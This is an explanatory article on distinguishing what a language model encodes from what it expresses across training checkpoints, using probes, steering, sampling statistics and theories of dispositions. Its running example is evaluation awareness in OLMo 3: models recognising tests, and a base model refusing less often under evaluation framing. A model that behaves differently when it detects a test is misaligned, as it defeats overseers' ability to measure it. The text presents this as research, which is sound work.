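# Telling latent knowledge apart from expressed disposition across training checkpoints

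## What an earlier checkpoint may lack, hold or leave unused

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that continues text, in stages, and some publish copies saved along the way, called checkpoints. A later checkpoint often does things that an earlier one does not. The training in between may have taught the model something new, or the earlier checkpoint may already have held the relevant information without using it in its output. Researchers therefore distinguish latent knowledge, which is information a checkpoint encodes but does not show in its ordinary outputs, from expressed disposition, which is what it tends to do under stated conditions, measured as a rate. They need to tell the two apart to say what a stage of training did to a model.

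Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured how often OLMo 3 models showed signs of recognizing a test. The research institute AI2 has released these models' weights for every stage of training. The researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another language model grade every answer for such signs. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with some sign rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.9% before the later training stages to 6.1% at the end of them. Such answers were still uncommon, and the whole increase was in the grade for weak or ambiguous signs.

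The two percentages fit several explanations. The early copy may have been unable to distinguish a test from a conversation. Or it may have been able to but had no habit of remarking on it, since most people who write text on the internet don't wonder whether someone is grading them. The set-up might also explain part of the difference, because Heidari and colleagues let the final model write out its reasoning before answering but took direct answers from the early one, which left less room for such remarks. In the early copy, too, a simple classifier working on the network's internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary user messages better than chance. Some trace of the distinction was therefore present before the remarks became more common, though this doesn't show whether the trace had any effect.

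### Training stages, checkpoints and activations

The weights of a network are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is the base model, which continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

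Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. OLMo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

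Each training stage has its own data. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, examined responses to safety prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-R1 had written these responses, and 21% contained remarks about being tested. Imitation could therefore explain the opening case. But a model can only imitate such remarks in the right places if it can recognize those places, and it may already have had that ability before fine-tuning.

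A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from a given point in training. Loading one gives a complete working model as it was at that point. For example, cbai-eval-awareness's public repository *OLMo-3-32B SFT* holds five checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, saved at the start and every 25 steps after that.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes a text, and unlike weights, they change with the input. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so each layer outputs 5,120 numbers for each token. A representation is a pattern in these activations that varies with some property of the input or of the answer.

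A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Heidari and colleagues used about the simplest kind. They reused sixteen pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether their wording suggests a real user or a test. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. A property is readable when a probe can predict it and suitable controls, such as a random direction, cannot.

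Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Patching means replacing activations or components with those from another input or checkpoint. If changing a representation changes the output in the expected way, the model uses that representation. Elicitation means bringing out a behavior the checkpoint can already produce, for instance with a better prompt, rather than teaching the checkpoint a new one.

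### Six states of the earlier checkpoint

With these terms one can list what might be true of an early checkpoint that does not show the behavior.

The earlier checkpoint may lack the concept. In the opening case, nothing in the base model would then differ between test prompts and other prompts, except what reflects surface features such as length or topic.

The concept may be in the weights without being readable in the activations. This is true of most of what a model has learned at any given moment. While the network processes a recipe, its activations need not contain any trace of the capital of Mongolia, even though the model could name it if asked. Likewise, a base model might complete a sentence about what benchmark questions look like, yet have nothing in its activations that marks the question it is processing as a benchmark question. This state is hard to establish because the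 first evidence for it is a failed probe, and probes fail for many reasons.

A model may also represent information that researchers can decode but the model does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to human vision, where scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property need not track how much the model's behavior depends on it.

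Or the checkpoint may use the representation for other outputs but not for this one. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a possible example. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model refused requests about 11 percentage points less often when the framing mentioned an evaluation than when it mentioned deployment. This checkpoint hardly ever remarks on tests, yet a cue about testing changed how often it refused. The comparison used only 20 items, and the model might have responded to the particular words of the framing rather than to any general concept of a test.

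The checkpoint may already show the behavior, but rarely. If a remark has an independent 0.9% chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 answers is 1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. Researchers who study reasoning use the same idea in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Lastly, the behavior may be available but suppressed, because one part of the network inhibits what other parts would produce. The earlier checkpoint need not be a base model. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that remarks about tests became common in supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. If we compare the DPO checkpoint with the reinforcement learning checkpoint that followed, the DPO checkpoint is the earlier one that lacks the behavior. DPO might have erased the habit, made it rare, or suppressed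 it.

These states should produce different results on the standard tests. Fine-tuning is one of these tests because a checkpoint that already has most of what a behavior needs should have less to learn. Researchers can measure how much it learns in bits as excess description length, the amount of generalizable information that a model absorbs from the fine-tuning data.

| State of the earlier checkpoint | Probe | Changing the representation | Many samples, other prompts | Fine-tuning on the behavior |
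|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | No better than controls | Nothing there to change | Behavior does not appear | Slow; the data must supply the concept |
| Stored but not readable | Fails on the tested inputs, may succeed after a cue | No effect until a cue activates the concept | A cue in the prompt may bring the behavior out | Fast, from few examples |
| Readable but not used | Succeeds | No measured output changes | Behavior does not appear, unless a prompt brings the representation into use | Fairly fast; the model must learn the link to the output |
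| Used for other outputs | Succeeds | Other outputs change, this behavior does not | Plain samples fail; a prompt that spells out the link may work | Fairly fast, for the same reason |
| Available but rare | Succeeds | The rate of the behavior moves | Behavior appears in a few of many samples | Very fast; training mostly raises a rate |
| Available but suppressed | Succeeds | Weakening the suppressing part releases the behavior | Rare in plain samples, common under prompts that get around the suppression | Very fast, perhaps even on data without the behavior |

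The entries are expectations and can fail in particular cases. A successful probe is consistent with four of the six states, so a paper that reports only that result shows rather little about why the checkpoint behaves as it does. Quick fine-tuning is evidence against absence, but it could occur whether the concept is stored but unreadable or readable but unused.

The table leaves out another possibility, that the checkpoint lacks something else the behavior requires. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked for remarks about tests in the written reasoning of five pretraining checkpoints. The first never produced reasoning in the required format. The last did so in 68% of cases, with remarks about tests in only about 1.2% of its reasoning. An early checkpoint that cannot write a chain of reasoning cannot mention a test in one, whatever its activations contain.

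### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a version of this problem. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separates competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist, like a child learning the language, has to infer the system of rules the speaker has mastered from such data. On Chomsky's view, dispositions to respond may be evidence for that system, but they cannot be the subject matter of linguistics.

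Under this distinction, a checkpoint's failure to show a behavior is evidence that it lacks the knowledge only after we have accounted for the other things the behavior needs, such as the reasoning format above. Chomsky also insists that speakers may be wrong about the rules they follow, and that a grammar specifies what a speaker knows, not what the speaker says about it. A model's own report of whether it can recognize a test is therefore also performance, and should get no special weight as evidence of what the model knows.

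Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, applied the idea to networks over the course of training. They trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted them for small blue ones, a combination missing from the training data. With plain prompts, some of five training runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, while the others failed. At each checkpoint, the researchers also tried adding a "blue" component to the model's internal vectors and, separately, exaggerating the color values in the prompt. Each method worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. In a test on photographs of faces, plain prompts for a woman with a hat still failed after two million steps, but interventions on the internal vectors produced such images.

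The timing suggests that the help the model gets from having "blue" added to its vectors does not fully explain the results. Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, and both began to work at roughly the same point whatever the random starting weights. Park and colleagues also took the module that processes the prompt from a final checkpoint that responded to plain prompts and patched it into earlier ones. The earlier checkpoints then produced the right images from about the time the other methods began to work. After step 6,000, it seems, the model mostly had to learn how to get from the prompt to a representation it already had. These are toy models compared with OLMo 3, and the researchers hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

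The analogy with Chomsky's speaker is imperfect. Chomsky can assume that every speaker has mastered a grammar and ask which one, whereas it is disputed whether a checkpoint has mastered anything relevant at all. He can also set aside tiredness and limited memory as obviously no part of knowing English. Knowledge and performance can't be separated as cleanly in a network, because the same training produces both the weights that encode a concept and the weights that fail to use it, and there is no agreed list of failures to excuse.

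The two uses of "competence" also differ in what they cover. Park and colleagues define a capability by whether any method of prompting or intervention can get the model to produce the output, so their definition concerns possible outputs. A grammar in Chomsky's sense describes knowledge and leaves open how a speaker produces a sentence. However, researchers who study networks have an advantage over linguists in 1965, because they can replace a model's internal components and linguists could not do the same with a speaker.

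### Masked dispositions

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which an object has a disposition that it doesn't show when tested. In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) describes a glass cup packed with an internal support that stops it from deforming when something hits it. The cup is as fragile as before, but it would no longer break if struck, because the packing masks its fragility. Johnston defines a mask as something extrinsic to both the object and the test conditions that causes a result inconsistent with the disposition's usual effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects this and other standard counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis, which defines a fragile glass as one that would break when struck. Johnston's is one of the best known.

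Johnston also describes the reverse. A gold chalice is not fragile, but it would break if dropped because an angel who finds it garish has resolved to shatter it when that happens. A prompt can similarly mimic a disposition that a language model lacks, if the prompt contains so many hints about testing that nearly any checkpoint would repeat them back.

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes the case most relevant to fine-tuning, in which an object lacks a disposition but testing for it would make the object acquire it quickly enough for the test to come out positive. Lewis calls this a finkish lack. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint to see whether it had a behavior carries the same risk, because the fine-tuning may create the behavior it was meant to detect. The amount of training therefore matters as much as whether the behavior appears.

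If the operator of a chatbot adds an instruction not to comment on tests, that instruction is a mask in Johnston's sense, since it lies outside the network and can be deleted. The term fits less well when the model learned the suppression in training, because that suppression is in the weights and is as much a part of the checkpoint as what it suppresses.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) describes an irascible man who feels his anger rise and bites his tongue. Bird is willing to treat the self-control as an antidote (his word for a mask) to an irascibility that persists throughout. A few years later, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird argued against explaining a person's failure to follow a rule by interfering dispositions within the same person, because some of the interference is relatively permanent and intrinsic.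 Handfield similarly holds, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, that dispositions have no intrinsic antidotes. Several others reject this view, and Lewis allows that one object can have two opposite dispositions at once, one of which would vanish if tested.

For checkpoints, the dispute is mostly about terminology. If removing one component makes a behavior appear, "suppressed" is a fair description of the mechanism. The further claim that the checkpoint was disposed to the behavior all along is doubtful, because the intact checkpoint rarely shows the behavior.

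Lewis suspects that talk of masks may just be a choice of description. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill and that antidotes mask this, or that it is disposed to kill when taken without an antidote. Stating an expressed disposition together with its conditions takes the second approach. Bird points out that this approach is limited because nobody can list every antidote in advance, and a condition that rules out all of them would rule out too much, since a treatment for arsenic does nothing against snake venom. Nobody can list every prompt that hides or releases a behavior either, so a negative result from elicitation covers only the prompts that someone tried.

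A fragile glass normally breaks when struck hard, whereas a language model samples its answers and may respond differently each time. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* discusses a philosophical counterpart, dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Manley and Wasserman the proposal that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. It is hard to say which cases count and with what weight. Experimenters with language models avoid this difficulty by stipulating a set of prompts and a sampling method, and the resulting rate holds for that choice.

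### Why "the model knows" needs a stated test

Findings about a checkpoint's knowledge depend on the method used as much as findings about its behavior do. Hu and colleagues base all their other principles on the idea that inferences about a network's mechanisms depend on how one measures it. They note that activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input or score the output.

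*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracks how well a probe can read the truth of statements from OLMo 3. With a million labeled examples, the probe error on the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered the error further at every number of labels tested. Whether truth counts as readable after 10,000 steps depends on how many labels the probe may have and how much error is acceptable.

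Measuring behavior involves the same kind of choices. In one experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the model has to pick the right one of nine numbered sentences. Its answer is whichever digit from 1 to 9 it rates as most likely, so guessing succeeds one time in nine. A base model that would have written a tenth sentence if left to continue freely still gets a score, and could do much better on this measure than in free text. Bharadwaj and Kirk report the rate of remarks about tests both over all outputs and over only those that completed the reasoning format, since the two can differ a good deal for early checkpoints. Heidari and colleagues used a grader instructed to choose the lower grade when in doubt, which lowers every rate.

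Saying only that the OLMo 3 base model "knows" when it is being tested therefore leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the claim. A fuller statement would include two results. In the model's activations, a direction derived from sixteen prompt pairs separates benchmark prompts from user messages better than chance. Of the model's direct answers to 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, sampled at temperature 1, 0.9% showed a sign of recognizing a test.

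## Choosing checkpoints and measuring behavior

Such a statement requires the earlier checkpoint, but many developers release only the finished model. Much of the public research on how behavior changes during training therefore relies on a few model families with published checkpoints.

### Families with released checkpoints

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia, a set of 16 language models, for studies of this kind (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained start, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so the evenly spaced checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The checkpoints cover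 only pretraining, so they can't show what post-training does.

AI2's OLMo families cover both.

| Family | Parameters | Pretraining checkpoints | Post-training checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model, dense at the start | None |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Many; those of the 7-billion model include steps 150 and 600 | After supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end |
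| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Step 0, then none before step 1,000; more from the later parts of pretraining | After each stage, with some intermediate steps |

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia and OLMo 2 to study early training because of the gap in OLMo 3's early checkpoints. The smaller OLMo 3 model processes about 4 million tokens per step and the larger about 8 million, so the gap covers about 4 billion and 8 billion tokens, respectively.

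Even Pythia's checkpoints can be too far apart. Early in training, Pythia-160M temporarily does worse than chance at completing sentences like "Ryan and Adam went to the store. Ryan gave the pen to" with the right name. To measure this dip in more detail, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, retrained the model, saved it every 50 steps, and found the lowest point at step 2,850. But the retrained model's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on held-out text differed from the released model's by 0.287 at step 1,000, and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on. The rerun is therefore better evidence about the shape of the dip than about its exact timing in the released model.

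Researchers also need to know which checkpoint a later one came from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the released sequence for OLMo 3 7B Instruct as base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and final model. But according to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, the supervised fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint that had already learned to write out its reasoning. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the base model therefore measures two rounds of fine-tuning. *Coopshift* (2026) describes a similar problem in the InternLM2 family, where the fine-tuned model came from internlm2-base-7b and not from internlm2-7b, a separate release that had additional pretraining.

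The term "base model" can mislead too, because OLMo pretraining ends with a phase called midtraining, which uses a smaller set of selected data. In *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on how-to procedures, OLMo 2 7B scored 10.4 before midtraining, 22.3 after it and 27.4 after post-training. Someone who compared only the first and last scores might credit post-training with the whole gain, though about 70% of it came from midtraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data for OLMo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The 0.9% in the opening case is therefore not the rate for a model trained only on ordinary documents.

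### Different labels on the same weights

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of probing and steering over the course of training, computed a content hash of each Pythia checkpoint's weights before using it. A content hash is a short string calculated from data, and two files practically never share one unless their data are identical. Training changes the weights at every step, so all the hashes within one run should differ, but for Pythia-2.8B, files with different step labels held identical weights.

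*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) traces five releases of the model on Hugging Face and finds that the last three releases of the version trained on the standard Pile were corrupt. In the newest, two file formats contained the same weights under every checkpoint label, and those weights were almost identical to the final weights of the deduplicated model. The third format contained the deduplicated model's weights at each step, so the weights a researcher loaded depended on the file format. EleutherAI had begun to fix the files by the time of Li's post.

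This error is especially bad for questions about latent knowledge because its results can be mistaken for a discovery. Someone who probed the repeated weights at "step 1,000" would find that the model already had every concept the finished model has.

Comparing hashes within the run catches the repeated weights but misses the step-by-step copies of the deduplicated model, because their hashes all differ from one another. Catching those copies requires comparing hashes across related runs. Exact hashes also miss near-copies. Li found those using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.99 for the suspicious pair but about 0.45 for two models that really came from separate runs.

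It is best to hash the weights themselves instead of the whole file. *Pythia Paths*, an unsigned note on the suite, describes two copies of a final checkpoint that match in one file format but differ in another, possibly because of a later conversion. The note also reports that until February 2026 the repositories for the standard 14- and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on the deduplicated text. Comparing hashes within a run would not reveal this. Recording the exact snapshot of each download, as *Answering in the User's Variety* does, at least lets others check later which weights a study used.

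### Prompts and scores that suit a base model

Chat models receive prompts in a template, with special markers around each speaker's turn. A base model may have seen few or none of these markers, so if it fails on a templated prompt, the template may be the reason. A fairer prompt presents the task as a document whose natural continuation would show the behavior, such as an exam with a few questions already answered. The examples shouldn't contain the behavior, since the base model may copy it.

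The later checkpoint should get the same document, and where possible both checkpoints should get both formats. If the gap appears only when each checkpoint gets its own format, the format may explain it. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which fixing the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. Sampling settings and the room allowed for reasoning should also match, which they did not in the opening case.

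Asking a question in only one wording is also not enough. Ettinger and colleagues dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. With only two checkpoints, such a switch could look like a gain in knowledge. Asking each question in several ways, with "yes" correct in half of them, exposes the switch. Comparing neighboring checkpoints also helps show how noisy a benchmark is. Ettinger and colleagues used the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B to estimate this for each benchmark. A difference between training stages means little if it is no larger than the differences between neighboring checkpoints.

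Small or early models often score at chance on a benchmark while still improving underneath. Researchers can detect this from the probability a model gives to the whole correct answer, which Ettinger and colleagues express in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer given the prompt) / number of bytes in the answer

Suppose the answer is "Ulaanbaatar", which takes 11 bytes. If an early checkpoint gives it a probability of 2⁻²², about one in four million, the score is 2 bits per byte. If a later checkpoint gives it 2⁻¹¹, or one in 2,048, the score is 1. The answer is now 2,048 times as likely, but a hundred samples from either checkpoint would probably not include it.

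Such an improvement may only mean that the model has learned to expect a city. Comparing the correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind helps. He and colleagues score a model by how often it prefers the correct option of two, so guessing gives 50%. This score ignores everything else the model might say, and both options may be very unlikely. Answer probabilities also work badly for behaviors that can take many forms, which have to be measured by sampling text. There are thousands of ways to refuse a request, so the probability of any one of them is a poor measure of how often the model refuses.

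Average scores can hide changes in both directions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before post-training and 60 after, it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count gains and losses separately, question by question. On multiple-choice questions, they also correct for guessing. Without this correction, a model that guesses independently each time among four options will appear to gain about 19 answers in 100 and lose about 19 (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875), even though it has learned and forgotten nothing.

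### Rare behavior

Suppose an earlier checkpoint never shows the behavior in n samples. If its true rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A thousand samples without the behavior are therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 cases in a million conversations. If a remark appears at the opening case's rate of 0.9%, one needs about 332 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

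A hundred answers to each of ten prompts make a thousand samples, but if the behavior depends mostly on the prompt, they are closer to ten independent samples. If each prompt either always triggers the behavior or never does, and none of the ten triggers it, the 95% upper bound on the rate among prompts of that kind is still 26%. Grading errors also matter when the behavior is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one answer in 200 would report about five cases per thousand answers from a checkpoint that never shows the behavior, so it's worth reading the flagged answers by hand.

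When a program can mark answers right or wrong, researchers often report pass@k, which figures heavily in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning. Drawing k answers once and checking for a success gives a very noisy estimate. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

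Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. With five answers, two correct, there are ten pairs. Three contain only wrong answers, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Plugging the observed rate of 2/5 into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0.64. This method underestimates pass@2 on average because it can count the same wrong answer twice in a pair. The combinations formula is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. A benchmark's pass@2 is the average of the estimates for its problems.

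An unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. With one correct answer in ten samples, the formula gives 0.1 for pass@1, 0.5 for pass@5 and 1 for pass@10, though all three estimates depend on a single success. With no correct answers, it gives 0 for every k. But if 100 samples are all wrong, the bound above still allows a true success rate of about 3%, and at that rate pass@100 would be 95%. Concluding that a checkpoint can't solve a problem within k attempts therefore requires many more than k samples.

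### Scores that make gradual change look sudden

A behavior that appears abruptly during a training stage looks like something the stage created. The scoring method can produce the same appearance. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each must be right, and errors are independent:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of no right answer in 100 questions |
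|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | Practically zero |

The first column rises evenly, while the second stays near zero and then shoots up.

Researchers first debated this effect when comparing small and large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better, with no gradual improvement in between. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. When they scored arithmetic answers by distance from the correct string, instead of as right or wrong, performance improved much more smoothly.

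That argument has held up as a warning about scores, and Ettinger et al. chose bits per byte for their small models partly because of it. But it does not show that all change is gradual. Du et al. reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores. He et al. measured six kinds of change in the weights of Pythia's output layer, without scoring any answers, and found them concentrated between about steps 512 and 1,600.

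Sampling can also act as a threshold. Many evaluations always take the model's most likely next token. If the chance of starting a refusal rises slowly from 40% to 60% and there is only one other possible token, such an evaluation will show no refusals at one checkpoint and only refusals at a later one.

Calling a behavior "present" once it passes a cutoff also assumes that it stays above the cutoff. In the small networks studied in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), runs could fall back below the 0.95 cutoff long after first passing it. The study therefore sorted checkpoints by whether the run had ever passed the cutoff, using a rule fixed before training the networks for the main test. Otherwise, some late checkpoints would have counted as early ones.

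A smooth average curve can hide abrupt learning. If a model learns a hundred facts abruptly, each at a different time, its average score rises in a nearly straight line. Plotting the probability of each fact's correct answer separately across checkpoints can distinguish this from slow improvement on every fact at once.

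## Probing each checkpoint for the concept

Curves like these show only when a model starts to give an answer, so researchers train probes to test whether its activations already carried the relevant distinction at an earlier checkpoint.

### Building and training a probe

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, looked for when in pretraining OLMo 2 1B begins to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The study follows a typical procedure, starting with 240 contrasting pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Only one word differs within each pair, so grammar and sentence length do little to help the probe tell the sentences apart.

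Every sentence then went through all 37 checkpoints, one per thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000, which cover about the first 76 billion tokens. At each of the model's 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence into a single list of numbers, h. Other studies use only the activations at the last token.

A linear probe computes

p(moral) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

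where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in the space of activations and labels a sentence by the side it falls on. Its score is its accuracy on held-out pairs. With 37 checkpoints and 16 layers, a single concept takes 592 probes.

Both sentences of a pair should go in the same set, either training or test, and preferably all pairs that share an important word should be kept together too. Otherwise the probe may succeed just by detecting a word from the training set. He et al. grouped their prompts this way for nearly all their probes.

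Reporting only the best layer also inflates the score. If 16 independent probes have learned nothing and each is tested on 80 sentences, the best of them will get about 60% right on average. Probes at neighboring layers aren't independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it's still safer to choose the layer on separate data or average over layers.

### Why a probe can score well without the concept

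A probe is a trained model too, and a flexible one can learn things that the network under study never learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

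| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real labels. However, the 1,000-unit probe learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

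*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in this control make an unnatural task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe reached 74% accuracy on random labels, and questions whether such success comes from the probe alone. This matters when comparing checkpoints. If individual words become harder to identify from the activations during training, accuracy on random labels will fall and selectivity will rise, even if the activations represent parts of speech just as they did before. It's therefore best to report both accuracies, not just the difference.

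The control should also test for the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in the activations from some point in a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often from earlier points, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control. In the opening case, a comparable shortcut would be the format of benchmark prompts.

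An untrained network is another useful baseline. Even with random weights, different words produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with untrained layers above the same word vectors, so accuracy alone barely shows the effect of training. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity. In a study of checkpoints, step 0 can serve as the untrained network if the developer has released it.

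A word-count baseline trains a classifier on which words each sentence contains, without using the language model. On Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs, it reached 0.86 accuracy, while probes on the untrained model averaged 0.59, so the untrained model was much easier to beat. At step 1,000, when the moral distinction has appeared by Reblitz-Richardson's criterion, average probe accuracy was 0.76, still below the word-count baseline.

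In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used a similar baseline for grammar. Their probe predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer scored 0.669, using only the last word before the verb scored 0.847, and the probe scored 0.93. The last word alone was therefore enough to achieve about two-thirds of the probe's gain over guessing the more common answer.

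### Counting the bits a probe needs

Accuracy also ignores how much effort the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that effort by treating probing as data compression. Imagine that Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob, who already has the activations. She sends a first block of labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

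bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a probe guesses on the first 100 and then gives every correct label a probability of 90%, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it guesses on the first 500 before reaching 90%, the total is about 576 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the activations made the property much easier to learn in the first case.

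On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov also found that description length gave the same ranking under ten probe settings, while accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them. Description length is also useful for comparing a series of checkpoints because it can keep falling after accuracy has leveled off.

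### Moral words and moral combinations

The accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's moral-word probe leveled off very early. It reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly moved for the remaining 32,000 steps. Three other sets of pairs gave slower curves:

| What differs within a pair | Word-count baseline | Step at which average accuracy first reaches 0.70 | Average accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
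| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Mild words that matter morally in context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

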